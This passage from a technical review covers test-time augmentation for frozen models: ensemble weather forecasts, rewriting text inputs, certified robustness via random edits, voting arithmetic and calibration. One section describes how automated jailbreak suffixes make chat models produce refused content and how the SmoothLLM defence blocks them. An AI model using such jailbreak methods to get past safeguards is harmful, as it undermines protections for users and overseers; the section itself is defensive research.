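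They then randomly perturbed the starting conditions and averaged 100 forecasts. The average was slightly less accurate than the single unperturbed forecast at one day ahead, but clearly more accurate beyond five days. The model takes 1.4 seconds per 24-hour step on an older graphics processor, so 100 week-long forecasts take about 16 minutes.

The perturbations were Perlin noise, a random pattern that varies smoothly from place to place. *Ensemble Graph Neural Networks for Probabilistic Sea Surface Temperature Forecasting* (2026) explains that independent noise at every grid point adds fine-grained speckle that real oceans and atmospheres do not have, whereas Perlin noise warms or cools whole regions together. The size of the noise usually depends on how much each quantity naturally varies, much as α does for a time series. *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather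 Models for Extreme Events* (2025) multiplies the noise by each variable's standard deviation over 1990–2020 and by an adjustable scale factor.

The amount of noise seems to matter more than its type. In *Uncertainty quantification for data-driven weather models* (2024), Perlin noise and independent Gaussian noise gave almost the same results on the Pangu model. The best noise factor in early trials was 0.001, compared with the 0.3 used for FourCastNet, an earlier AI weather model.

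*FuXi* (2023) combines 49 Perlin perturbations of the input with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network in each run. Because dropout also changes the model, these results do not show what input noise achieves alone.

### Why averaging suits errors that grow

A simple model reproduces the pattern of a small loss at one day and a clear gain after five. Let m be the average of all the future states that are compatible with what forecasters know now. The real weather will differ from m by a random amount with variance v. Suppose that each perturbed forecast also differs from m by an independent random amount with variance v. Then the expected squared errors are

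one perturbed forecast: 2v

average of n perturbed forecasts: v + v/n

In the first day or so, small errors grow roughly in proportion to their size, so the model behaves almost like a linear function and the unperturbed forecast is close to m. Its squared error is about v, slightly lower than the 1.01v for the average of 100 forecasts. After a week, the storm positions in the unperturbed forecast are no more likely than those in any other ensemble member, so its squared error approaches 2v. The average's squared error is still 1.01v, so its root-mean-square error is about 29% lower.

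Averaging reduces error at long range by removing unpredictable detail. When a storm is misplaced, the unperturbed forecast is too high at the storm's centre and too low beside it. The average lowers the first and raises the second, so curvature and error tend to have opposite signs, which is the condition for averaging to help. This theoretical model assumes a perfect weather model and noise of the right size, and real ensembles don't fully meet either assumption.

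AI weather models already underestimate extremes, and tests in *Pangu-Weather* show that the underestimation grows with the length of the forecast. Averaging 100 forecasts flattens the extremes further. The average may have the lowest squared error and still miss a hurricane's peak winds. The individual forecasts are more useful for predicting those winds.

The gain also requires small differences to grow as the model runs. If a frozen model damps them, the forecasts stay close together and their average differs little from the single run. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) compares 16-member ensembles from AI models with ensembles from a physics-based model, matching their initial spread so that only the growth differs. One AI model's forecasts vary randomly even when its inputs are identical, so the experimenters fixed its random seed to ensure that all the differences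 came from the perturbed starting conditions.

Yin and colleagues have no such control. Their language models also choose digits at random, so ten runs give ten different forecasts to combine even without added noise. On ETTh2, taking the median of ten noise-free runs instead of using a single run lowered GPT-3.5's MSE from 0.067 to 0.042.

In the preprint, noise did not consistently help a language model more on longer forecasts, although one might expect it to, as with the weather, because the model also feeds its own output back in, digit by digit. The results cover two forecast lengths for each of seven series, 96 and 192 steps for six of them and 24 and 36 for the flu data. At the longer length, the percentage gain in MAE was clearly larger on two series, smaller on three and about the same on two.

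Like the language-model results, the weather results do not involve a designed or measured distribution shift. The Pangu model was trained on weather up to 2017 and tested mainly on 2018, using the same kind of reconstructed data. The added noise represents uncertainty about the forecast's starting conditions, which exists even when the climate, instruments and data format are the same as in training.

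## Random edits and rewrites for text inputs

Language models split text into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks) and identify each by its position in a fixed list. Neighboring entries may be unrelated and have nothing between them, so a token can't be changed slightly the way Gaussian noise changes a pixel value. Texts also vary in length, whereas the usual distances between inputs assume a fixed number of values (Huang, Ohrimenko et al., 2025, *AdaptDel*).

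Random edits to text can be used in place of noise. Character edits insert or replace letters, like typos. Deletion removes whole words, and masking replaces them with a placeholder. *CluCERT* (2025) masks words and fills the gaps with words of similar meaning. Users can also ask a second language model to paraphrase the text. All of these methods change only the input text, so they work through an API.

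Users with access to a model's internals can add Gaussian noise to its embeddings, the lists of numbers that the network's first step produces from the tokens. *Smoothed Embeddings for Robust Language Models* (2025) smooths chat models this way. However, the resulting certified radius is a distance between embeddings, and according to Huang and colleagues, such certificates typically don't cover even one edit to the text itself.

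Random edits and rewrites correct different mistakes. If one odd string of characters causes a classifier's error, random edits break the string in most copies, and the vote then depends on the remaining text. If a classifier trained on product reviews misclassifies a tweet because of unfamiliar slang, deleting words leaves the rest of the slang in place, and adding typos makes the text even less like the reviews. Rewriting the tweet in plain prose may bring it closer to the training data, much as a denoiser does for a damaged image.

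### Rewriting the input for a frozen classifier

O'Brien and colleagues tested rewriting in 2024 with three frozen models. They had trained two older language models, BERT and T5, separately on each task, and gave the third, Falcon-7b, only 16 labelled examples in its prompt. Another language model, Stable Beluga 2, wrote four new versions of each input. The frozen classifier labelled these and the original, and the researchers averaged its probabilities (BERT) or took a majority vote (T5 and Falcon).

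Stable Beluga 2 rewrote the inputs using two different prompts. The first contained an instruction to paraphrase the text. The second, called in-context rewriting, also included a sample of 16 unlabelled training texts and an instruction to write in their style.

There were three tasks, each with its own shifted test data:

- Sentiment: trained on Amazon reviews and tested on three other collections, one of them made up of tweets.
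- Toxicity: trained on readers' comments from a news site and tested on three other collections, including AdvCivil, an adversarial version of the training data.
- News topics: trained on news articles and tested on the same kind of articles rewritten as social-media posts.

The table shows the change in accuracy on the shifted data compared with a clean run, in percentage points, averaged over the three tasks.

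| Alteration | BERT | T5 | Falcon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting words | −0.3 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Substituting words | −0.5 | −1.9 | −1.5 |
| Translating into German and back | +2.9 | +1.1 | −0.6 |
| Paraphrasing | +4.8 | +3.4 | −0.1 |
| In-context rewriting | +4.5 | +2.7 | −0.7 |

Word-level edits lowered the average accuracy of all three models, even though BERT chose the new words to fit their context. In-context rewriting did best on sentiment and news for BERT and T5, and O'Brien and colleagues call it the best method overall, but plain paraphrasing has a higher average because it did much better on toxicity. For BERT, nearly all of that advantage comes from AdvCivil, where paraphrasing reached 63.0% and in-context rewriting 51.8%. The two methods were within a point of each other on the other two toxicity sets.

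In-context rewriting helped BERT mostly on shifted data, raising its accuracy by 4.5 points there and by 0.9 points on ordinary test data. Averaging over altered photographs on CIFAR-10, by contrast, helped at least as much on ordinary images as on shifted ones. But the gains from rewriting are small compared with the accuracy lost to the shift. BERT's sentiment accuracy was 57.2% on the shifted sets after rewriting, compared with 90.9% on Amazon reviews. Rewriting also lowered T5's accuracy on ordinary news articles by 2.9 points.

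Rewriting did not make the text much more similar to the training data. O’Brien and colleagues measured the similarity between the average embedding of the Amazon reviews and that of one shifted set, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The similarity was 0.33 before rewriting and 0.34 after. Rewriting may have helped mainly by making unusual text more conventional, which would also explain why plain paraphrases did so well.

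Rewriting can also change the content that determines the label. On the toxicity task, rewriting helped only with non-toxic comments. This could be because the rewriting model tones down hateful comments, but the experiments do not test that explanation. On the shifted toxicity data, Stable Beluga 2 scored 71.8% when it classified the comments itself, which was better than BERT with rewriting, but it did worse than BERT with rewriting on the other two tasks.

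### Rewriting only the uncertain inputs

Four rewrites per input are expensive, and they rarely change a confident prediction. O’Brien and colleagues therefore compute the entropy of the classifier's probabilities on the original text,

H = −Σ p · log p

and rewrite only if H exceeds a threshold. With three classes, probabilities of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.11, while 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15 give 1.01, close to the maximum of 1.10. They chose the threshold on ordinary labelled data, so the rule needs no labels from the shifted data.

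For BERT with in-context rewriting, the rule cut the number of inputs rewritten by 58% on average. On sentiment, it rewrote 57% of inputs and kept 4.3 of the 5.1 points gained. On toxicity, it rewrote 67% and kept 4.5 of 7.2 points. On news, it rewrote 4% and kept about half of the 1.2-point gain. The rule cannot correct confident mistakes, and it needs probabilities, which some APIs do not return.

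### Paraphrases and newer language models

O'Brien and colleagues doubted that rewriting would help people who use a large language model as their classifier, because it did not help Falcon. Later results are mixed. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) applied in-context rewriting to three open models and tested them on sentences from movie reviews with adversarially altered instructions. Accuracy rose from 77.4% to 80.9% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, barely changed for the smaller version and fell from 80.2% to 69.2% for Mixtral. After rewriting, Mixtral correctly labelled more of the positive sentences but also mislabelled many negative ones as positive.

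Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Test-Time Augmentation for LLMs*, ran a cleaner comparison on Claude 4.5 Haiku, using 400 questions from each of six benchmarks. Because the model's answers vary even when the question stays the same, they compared voting over answers to altered versions of a question with voting over repeated answers to the original.

| What varied between runs | Questions with disagreement | Gain over one run |
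|---|---|---|
| Only the model's random choices | 22.8% | +0.9 points |
| Wording (paraphrases) | 27.4% | +1.8 points |
| Spelling (random typos) | 37.8% | +1.2 points |

Typos caused the most disagreement, but much of it came from wrong answers. Paraphrases had a statistically significant advantage over asking again, but the advantage of typos was not significant. None of these benchmarks was chosen to represent a distribution shift, so the gains are in general accuracy.

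The benefit also shrank as the models got stronger. On a multilingual benchmark of 400 questions, paraphrases raised accuracy by 2.75 points for Haiku, 2 for the larger Sonnet and 0.25 for Opus, the largest. Typos lowered Opus's accuracy by 1.25 points. The two Opus changes amount to one question and five questions, so they show little except that Opus had no large gain. Haiku with paraphrases (82.5%) still scored below a single run of Sonnet (85.5%).

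Researchers disagree about how much wording matters. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) catalogues 68 text perturbations, measures how well each preserves meaning, and reports that meaning-preserving changes "routinely move model answers". Hua and colleagues, as cited by Kozodoi and colleagues, attribute much of this sensitivity to scoring programs that accept answers only in a rigid format.

Paraphrasing can seriously hurt performance when a model was fine-tuned on only one wording of each instruction. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, studied OpenVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm from camera images and written instructions. It had been fine-tuned on ten tasks, each with one fixed instruction. It succeeded in 85.6% of attempts with the original instruction and 47.6% with a paraphrase. The researchers then ran the model on four wordings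 at each step and executed the action closest to the other three. This succeeded in 68.8% of attempts when the four included the original, well below using the original alone, and in 53.2% with three paraphrases and no original.

They explain the failure by splitting the error of an average over K wordings into two parts:

expected squared error = |average of the bₖ|² + (1/K²) · Σₖ vₖ

Here bₖ is the systematic error that wording k causes, and vₖ is the variance of the model's random choices under that wording. Unlike the variance, the systematic error shrinks only if the errors from different wordings cancel. Asking four times with the same paraphrase raised success from 47.6% to 58.0%, which shows there was some variance to remove, but most of the loss remained.

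An automatic check passed all the paraphrases, but one of the experimenters judged that 32% of them changed the task. Rewording hurt performance by a similar amount on the faithful paraphrases. To help such a model, rewriting would have to turn the user's phrasing back into the training sentence.

### How often a changed word survives

Random edits, unlike rewrites, have a guarantee much like the certified radius for images. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019) proved it for inputs made of separate symbols in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*. The user keeps each symbol with probability α and otherwise replaces it with a random alternative. The certificate is a whole number r such that changing r or fewer symbols cannot alter the majority vote. Their proof, like the Gaussian one, is based on the classifier that would lose the most votes.

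Lee and colleagues note that the method covers fixed-length token sequences, but they tested it on images and molecules. For 53.8% of ImageNet images, the predicted label was correct and no change to a single colour value could alter it. For seven such changes, the figure was 17.6%. A certificate derived from Gaussian noise gave 37.2% for one change and 13.8% for seven. They had trained the classifiers on inputs with the noise added.

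Word deletion gives a simpler version that one can work out by hand. Suppose the user deletes each word with probability 0.9, and an attacker has replaced one word. The new word survives in 10% of the copies. The other 90% look exactly as they would have without the attack, so the attacker can affect at most a tenth of the votes. If the attacker replaces r words and the deletion probability is ψ, at least one of them survives with probability 1 − ψʳ. A label that had a share pA of the votes before the attack therefore keeps at least

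pA − (1 − ψʳ)

and it still wins if this is above one half. The table assumes that pA is 95%.

| Deletion probability | One changed word survives | At least one of three survives | Changed words certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 87.5% | 0 |
| 70% | 30% | 65.7% | 1 |
| 80% | 20% | 48.8% | 2 |
| 90% | 10% | 27.1% | 5 |
| 95% | 5% | 14.3% | 11 |

The certificate is pessimistic because it assumes that every copy with a surviving changed word votes wrongly. *RobustMask* (2025), a defence for search-ranking models, builds on the observation that attacks usually need several changed words together. At a deletion probability of 50%, three changed words all survive in only 12.5% of copies, so the vote may still be correct by a wide margin even though the certificate provides no guarantee.

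Useful certificates need heavy deletion, and a 40-word text with 90% deletion has about four words left. Topic classification of news can tolerate this, since one word such as "goalkeeper" often identifies the topic. *MaskPure* (2024) reports that when an earlier method, RanMASK, masked 90% of the words in news articles instead of 40%, its accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.1% and the median number of certified word changes rose from one to five. Sentiment classification is more fragile. In "the film was not good", 90% deletion leaves "good" without "not" in 9% of copies and both words in only 1%. A frozen classifier that was not trained on such fragments may label them almost arbitrarily.

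Attackers can also add or remove words, which changes the length of the text. *RS-Del* (2023) extended the guarantee to these edits while still using only random deletion. If an attacker inserts r words, the noise deletes all of them with probability ψʳ, leaving a noisy copy of the original. The label therefore keeps at least ψʳ · pA of the votes. At ψ = 0.9 and pA = 95%, this certifies the label against six inserted words.

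Huang and colleagues increase the deletion probability with text length, because longer texts stay recognisable with more words missing. They report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. A 200-word text with 30,000 possible replacements per word has six million one-word changes, so 30 orders of magnitude correspond to only roughly four or five more edits.

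A guarantee of this size covers a few typos or planted words. Turning a news article into a social-media post changes most of its words, so such guarantees are not useful for that shift.

### SmoothLLM

The best-known use of random edits with frozen chat models is a defence against jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model produce content it would normally refuse to produce. Some jailbreaks append a string of seemingly meaningless characters that an automated search has found. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, noticed that these strings are fragile, and that changing a tenth of their characters often made the attack fail. Their procedure has four steps:

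1. Make N copies of the whole prompt and randomly change q% of the characters in each.
2. Run the frozen model on every copy.
3. Use an automatic judge to decide whether each response is a jailbreak, and take a majority vote.
4. Return one of the responses that agree with the vote.

One well-known jailbreak attack succeeded on 98% of prompts with Vicuna and 51% with Llama 2. SmoothLLM reduced both figures to below 1% when it used more than six copies of each prompt and replaced characters at random. Against jailbreaks written in ordinary language, it only halved the success rate on Vicuna and GPT-4, though it cut the rate 29-fold on GPT-3.5. These jailbreaks don't rely on a fragile string that random edits can break, and a sentence with a few typos is usually still understandable.

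The procedure depends on its judge. A user with a reliable judge could check the response from the clean run and withhold it if the judge flags it. The vote is most useful when the judge makes mistakes or when the user wants a proper answer instead of a withheld one.

### What the guarantee assumes

Robey and colleagues prove a formula for the chance that SmoothLLM blocks an attack. They assume that the attacking string is "k-unstable", meaning that the attack always fails if at least k of its characters change. Suppose a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the attacking string, and q, the share of characters changed in each copy, is 10%, or 24 characters. If k is 8, the attack fails on about 86% of copies, because at least eight of the changes fall within the attacking string. A majority vote over ten copies, with ties counting as blocked, then blocks the attack about 99.9% of the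 time.

This is weaker than a certified radius, which requires no assumption about the model, because the user has to assume a value of k for unseen attacks.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption on Llama 2 and Vicuna and found that it "rarely holds in practice". The attack success rate fell gradually as more characters changed and did not reach zero. One of their fitted curves for Llama 2 gives a success rate of 9.7% at ten changed characters and levels off at 4.3%. They replace the assumption with a weaker one, that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes. In the example, setting ε = 0.05 lowers the chance of blocking the attack in one copy to 0.82, and the vote still blocks the attack about 99.6% of the time.

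The small drop is reassuring only if ε holds for each attack separately. Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from success rates pooled over many attacks. A pooled rate of 5% could mean that every attack survives 5% of the edits, in which case the vote blocks nearly all of them. It could also mean that one attack in twenty survives almost any edit, and the vote would let that one through. They acknowledge that they tested only models with seven billion parameters and that their curves may not carry over to other attacks.

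Their analysis also excludes attackers who adapt to the edits. Robey and colleagues did test such an attack, optimised against a smoothed stand-in for their defence, and it was no stronger than the ordinary one. This is only modest evidence that the defence resists adaptive attackers, because the attack on the stand-in may have been weak.

### The cost on ordinary prompts

SmoothLLM scrambles every prompt, including the majority that are not attacks. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, changing 5% of the characters and using 20 copies of each prompt lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3% and Vicuna's from 77.4% to 71.9%. The loss grew with the percentage of characters changed. Too many edits can also weaken the defense. At 20%, the models often replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, and some judges counted that reply as a jailbreak.

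Robey and colleagues describe a variant that avoids the loss. It declares a jailbreak only if all the copies produce one, and otherwise returns the model's response to the original prompt. On a test of instruction following, it matched the undefended model. As described, however, the variant would return the jailbroken response to the original prompt when an attack fails on every edited copy. They report about the same protection as before, so their implementation presumably differs from the description.

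They also suggest replacing the character edits with paraphrases. A paraphrase would probably drop a meaningless string and should damage ordinary questions less than typos do. But a faithful paraphrase would preserve the meaning of a harmful request written in ordinary language.

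## Choosing the noise, the number of runs and the way to combine them

A user who adds noise to a frozen model's inputs has to choose the kind of noise, its level, the number of runs and a rule for combining the outputs into one answer. The user can work out the number of runs mostly by arithmetic, but needs labelled examples to make the other choices. Some of those examples should include the kind of shift the user expects.

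### The kind of noise

The noise should vary the same property of the input that the shift changed. If a new scanner makes every image brighter, random changes in brightness bring some copies back near the old level, while independent pixel noise hardly changes the overall brightness. Kumar and colleagues used the same idea when they randomised colour to guarantee accuracy under colour shifts.

Imitating the shift can be a mistake when the inputs are already corrupted by random noise. Adding noise to a noisy image moves every copy further from the training data, and an alteration that removes noise may be more informative. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, applied six mild alterations to images and measured how well the model's responses could be used to detect its errors. A slight blur was the most informative alteration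 on images corrupted with noise.

A user who cannot predict the shift can mix several kinds of perturbation. In *Improving Calibration of Black-Box Radiology AI Using Test-Time Augmentation*, Le, Paschali and colleagues (2026) combined scaling, rotation, shearing, motion blur, noise and undersampling of CT scans, each at three strengths. A radiologist checked that all 18 perturbations were plausible. Medium undersampling corresponds to roughly half the radiation dose. For a model that detects blood clots in the lungs, the full mix made the probabilities more trustworthy than any single type or strength did. For a model that detects bleeding in the skull, smaller sets did about as well.

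### The noise level

The same σ can change far more predictions on one dataset than on another. In Kalita and Singh's tests, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 changed 1.8% of the predictions that frozen networks made on one set of photographs, and 21.9% on small retinal scans. The distance an alteration moves an image is also a poor guide to how many predictions it will change. JPEG compression moved CIFAR-10 images half as far as a 10% brightness change did, but it changed 21.7% of predictions, compared with 2.8% for the brightness change.

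The level therefore has to come from data:

1. Collect labelled examples from the shifted source and divide them into a tuning set and a test set.
2. Try several levels on the tuning set and on ordinary data, including a level of zero.
3. Keep the level with the best accuracy on the shifted tuning set, provided that the loss on ordinary data is acceptable.
4. Measure accuracy once on the test set.

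For time series, the levels that worked for language models, 0.005 to 0.02 of the series' standard deviation, are a reasonable place to start.

Tuning on ordinary data alone will usually select the weakest noise, since the noise has little to correct. When Kalita and Singh chose among five strengths on ordinary images, they selected the weakest in 40 of 42 runs.

Tuning on the wrong shift may be no better. Kalita and Singh fitted a formula that predicts errors from the model's confidence and its reactions to the six alterations. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct prediction ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The table shows how much including the reactions improved AUROC over confidence alone on noise-corrupted images.

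| Images used to fit the formula | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| The same corruption | +0.13 |
| Other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
| Ordinary images | +0.009 |
| Other families, such as blur and weather | +0.002 |

This experiment concerns error detection, so it is only indirect evidence about σ. Direct tests of whether a tuned σ carries over to a new shift are hard to find. A cautious user would tune σ on one new scanner and test it on another.

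The separate test set matters most when the tuning set is small. With 200 labelled images, a two-point difference in accuracy is four images, and the best of ten noise levels will score higher on those images than it would on new ones.

### How many runs a vote needs

Suppose that a share p of noisy runs give the majority answer and the rest give one other answer. In n runs, the majority answer gets np votes on average, with a standard deviation of √(np(1 − p)). It wins if it gets more than n/2 votes, so the average has to lie z standard deviations above n/2, where z depends on how sure the user wants to be. Solving for n gives

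n = z² · p(1 − p)/(p − ½)²

For the vote to return the majority answer 97.5% of the time, z is 1.96. The formula then gives 380 runs for p = 0.55 and five for p = 0.83, the share in the toy classifier's thin band. The approximation is rough for so few runs. By exact count, five runs return the majority answer 96.3% of the time and seven runs 98.1%. The table uses exact counts, with an odd number of runs to avoid ties.

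| Share of runs giving the majority answer | Runs needed for 97.5% | Model calls for 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | about 380 | 380,000 |
| 60% | 95 | 95,000 |
| 70% | 23 | 23,000 |
| 83% | 7 | 7,000 |
| 90% | 5 | 5,000 |

When there are more than two labels, the gap between the top two determines the number:

n = z² · [pA + pB − (pA − pB)²]/(pA − pB)²

If 45% of runs output "dog", 35% output "wolf" and the rest scatter, the user needs about 300 runs to identify the most common answer reliably. Halving the gap between the top two answers roughly quadruples that number. *BARS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that, at least with two possible answers, any procedure that reliably identifies the majority answer needs an expected number of runs that grows with the inverse square of the gap.

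The advice above is for finding the smoothed model's answer, which may be wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) restates Condorcet's jury theorem for repeated model runs, under which voting over more runs drives accuracy towards 100% if each run is right more than half the time. If there are only two possible answers and each run is right less than half the time, voting drives accuracy towards zero. For example, if each noisy run then has a 45% chance of being right, a vote of 380 runs returns the wrong answer 97.5% of the time.

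For a numerical output, the variance of the average over n noisy runs falls as 1/n, and a small pilot is enough to choose n. If ten pilot runs have a standard deviation of 0.08 and the user wants the average to be within 0.02 of its long-run value 95% of the time, n has to be about (1.96 · 0.08/0.02)², or 62 runs.

### Spending runs where they matter

The user doesn't know p in advance, and it varies from input to input. Some runs can still be saved without changing the answer. *EMS* (2026), a method for votes among several AI agents, stops as soon as the remaining votes cannot change the winner. With seven planned runs, that happens when a label reaches four votes, which takes 4.8 runs on average if p is 0.83.

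Stopping as soon as the lead looks large is riskier, because each extra check is another chance for luck to produce a lead. *Best-of-∞* (2025) points out that a valid test must correct for the repeated checks and for the number of possible answers.

Some inputs are so close to a tie that no practical number of runs will settle them. If a person can handle those cases, it may be better to abstain. The rule by Liu and colleagues stops early, takes a vote or abstains, depending on the estimated gap. They tested it on repeated answers from a small language model to unaltered mathematics questions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, it used 22.3% fewer runs than a fixed eight per question but abstained on 18.8% of the questions. On the harder MATH set, it abstained on about half and was right on 82.5% of the rest. These results come from a version of the rule without proven error limits,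 because the version with them needs more runs than the tests allowed. Neither version can detect when the majority answer is wrong.

Another way to reduce computation is to do extra runs only on inputs where the clean run is uncertain, as O'Brien and colleagues did with rewrites. In *When Do Histology Foundation Models Need Geometric Test-Time Augmentation?*, Chen, Foit and colleagues (2026) classified tissue images with frozen encoders and averaged over the eight rotations and reflections of each image. On a task with 31 tissue types, this raised accuracy by 0.5 points for encoders trained on tissue and by about 2 points for general-purpose ones. Most of the gain remained when they altered only the 13% of images with the highest prediction entropy, which reduced the average number of runs per image from eight to about 1.9.

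### Combining the outputs

A classifier computes unbounded scores called logits and converts them into probabilities. To combine several noisy runs, the user can average the logits, average the probabilities or count votes, and *StableTTA* (2026) notes that the three methods can disagree. Suppose three noisy runs of a two-class classifier give "cat" a probability of 0.999, 0.2 and 0.2. "Cat" loses the vote two to one and also loses on average probability, which is 0.47. Averaging the logits gives "cat" a probability of 0.80, because the logit for 0.999 is large enough to outweigh the other two.

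Such cases are probably rare in practice. Chen and colleagues got the same average gain from logits and probabilities, to within 0.01 points. Voting discards the model's confidence, but it works with an API that returns only labels, and the certified radius depends on it. For numerical outputs such as forecasts, the median is like a vote because one extreme run cannot move it far.

When a model generates text word by word, the averaging can happen at each step. Kaya, Elliott and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models*, gave a small model eight altered versions of each image and question and averaged its next-token probabilities. Its mean score over nine benchmarks rose from 43.8 to 47.9. The gain was 2.7 points without the two benchmarks on which the model scored zero with unaltered inputs. Voting on the finished answers scored 40.9, worse than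 using unaltered inputs. Most of that loss came from one multiple-choice benchmark, where the score fell from 68.5 to 3.6, probably because the vote mishandled the answer format.

The choice of combining rule affects the quality of the probabilities more than it affects the label. Le and colleagues compared several rules by calibration error, the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the condition is present. The table shows results for the lung and skull detectors.

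| Rule | Lung clots | Bleeding in the skull |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run only | 0.239 | 0.051 |
| Plain average of the clean run and 18 copies | 0.161 | 0.058 |
| Highest probability for each class | 0.336 | 0.229 |
| One learned weight per copy | 0.159 | 0.043 |
| Learned weights, blended with the clean run | 0.109 | 0.029 |

Taking the highest probability uses only the copy on which the model is most confident, and it made both detectors much worse. Weighting each run by its confidence also favors confident runs, but less strongly, and it made little difference on Medeiros's medical images.

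The best rule mixes the weighted average of the copies with the clean run's probabilities. It limits the average's share of the mix so that the clean run's label stays the same, unless the average is clearly more confident. The detectors did not get better at separating sick patients from healthy ones. Le and colleagues fitted the weights on about 2,000 labelled scans from the same source as the test scans, so the results do not show how well the weights would work on a new scanner.

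Learned weights can also show which edits are useless. *Test-time augmentation improves efficiency in conformal prediction* (Shanmugam, Lu and colleagues, 2025) fitted weights to 12 image edits, and blur, reduced sharpness and shearing consistently got a weight of zero. The weighted average raised a frozen ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 76.1% to 77.1%, compared with 76.4% for a plain average. With only a crop and a flip, the plain average did as well as the learned weights.

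The simplest protection against bad copies is to keep the clean run and give it a fixed share of the total weight. If it has the same weight as each noisy copy, its influence shrinks as copies are added.

### Adding a single copy

Bai and colleagues also tested the trade-off between accuracy and diversity in their formula by adding one altered copy of each image. They distorted the image's shape, added noise and had a diffusion model redraw it, guided by the original. Then they averaged the frozen network's features for the original and the redrawn copy, weighting them equally.

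The task was to assign an image to one of five classes, given one labelled example of each. One frozen model scored 63.3% without copies. The table shows its score with one copy at different settings. A noise level of 1 hides the image completely before it is redrawn.

| Added copy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Redrawn, noise level 0.2 | 63.5% |
| Redrawn, noise level 0.7 | 67.1% |
| Redrawn, noise level 1.0 | 67.0% |
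| Redrawn at 0.7 without guidance from the original | 53.9% |
| Ordinary rotations, distortions and colour changes | 57.9% |
| A real second photograph of the same kind of object | 78.0% |

Weak noise gives a copy too similar to the original to add much diversity. Without guidance, the copy often shows something different, and the model's lower accuracy on the copy outweighs the benefit of diversity.

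The gain depends on copying the labelled examples as well as the test image. With a different frozen model, copying only the test image raised accuracy from 60.0% to 60.2%, which is well within the margin of error, while copying both raised it to 62.9%. An ordinary frozen classifier has no labelled examples to copy at inference, so its gain will probably be closer to the smaller one.

### Smaller prediction sets

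Test-time augmentation can be useful even when it rarely changes the top label. Conformal prediction returns a set of candidate labels, and smaller sets are more useful. Shanmugam and colleagues gave conformal prediction a weighted average of the model's probabilities over altered copies of the input, instead of the probabilities from the clean run. The sets shrank by 10% on average on ordinary images and by 14% on ImageNet photographs with four kinds of corruption. At a coverage target of 99% on ordinary ImageNet images, the average set fell from 37.8 labels to 31.2.

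Averaging corrected the top label in only 3% of the cases where the prediction set shrank. It mostly moved the correct label up from far down the list, for example from 200th place to 100th, so conformal prediction needed fewer wrong labels to include it.

Shanmugam and colleagues report that, under shift, the prediction sets contained the correct label at least as often with the copies as without them. Ordinary conformal prediction missed its coverage target on the corrupted images, and averaging did not fix this. The copies were made with edits such as crops, colour changes and flips, not random noise. The weights were learned on ordinary images and the benefit persisted on corrupted ones, which is more encouraging than what Kalita and Singh found for error detection. The user needs to set aside some labelled data for the weights (a fifth, in these experiments), because reusing the calibration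 examples would break the coverage guarantee.

### Agreement as a sign of reliability

Since the noisy runs are already available, one might use their agreement to decide which predictions to trust. The drift gate uses a similar signal to detect attacked images. The alternative is to use the model's own confidence, the highest probability in the clean run, which takes no extra computation.

Kalita and Singh found that confidence usually detects errors better than agreement does. They scored agreement by how often the label survived the six alterations and how much the confidence moved. Over 16 combinations of frozen network and dataset, this score detected errors with an AUROC of 0.819, compared with 0.876 for confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as long to compute. They argue that a mild alteration can flip a label only if the top two logits were already close, which the clean run shows directly.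 Correct and wrong predictions with the same gap between logits moved by almost the same amount.

Averaging confidence over altered copies did better than measuring disagreement. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, averaging reached 0.939, compared with 0.920 for the clean run's confidence.

Agreement adds information when the model's confidence is distorted. On noise-corrupted images, where the models were badly overconfident, the agreement score beat the gap between the top logits by 0.05 to 0.11, though it did worse on blurred images. For attacks that changed images by up to 2/255, it separated attacked images from clean ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. Attacks designed to cause stable errors could push the score below 0.1, but only 6% to 9% of them succeeded.

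The same experiments include a case of stable errors. A frozen ResNet-18 classified 63% of retinal scans correctly and kept the same label under 91% of the alterations. It recognised only 12% of scans showing drusen, small deposits under the retina, and its wrong answers on them were as stable as any others. Drusen had been rare in training. Adjusting the models to the class frequencies in the test set, without noise, raised their average detection rate for drusen from 14% to 53%.

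### A test for a frozen model

A user can find out whether noise helps a particular model by comparing four procedures on labelled original data and labelled shifted data:

- One clean run.
- One noisy run. The average accuracy of all the individual noisy runs is a steadier estimate than one draw.
- Many noisy runs, combined with the chosen rule.
- The same number of runs on the unaltered input, combined in the same way. Only models that answer randomly, such as most chat models, need this one.

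The last comparison should change only the noise. Kaya and colleagues found that voting over altered inputs beat voting over repeated answers to the unaltered input, by 40.9 to 36.4. But they always used the model's most likely token on the altered inputs and sampled tokens at random on the unaltered ones, so the comparison changed both the input and the way tokens were chosen.

With 500 original and 500 shifted examples and 20 runs of each kind, a model that answers randomly needs 40,000 calls, since the clean run can be one of the 20 unaltered runs. Otherwise 21,000 are enough. The user should count how many wrong answers the noisy combination corrects, c, and how many right answers it spoils, s. The difference is probably real if

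|c − s| > 2√(c + s)

Correcting 40 answers and spoiling 20 passes this test, while correcting 30 and spoiling 20 does not.

| Result | Likely meaning |
|---|---|
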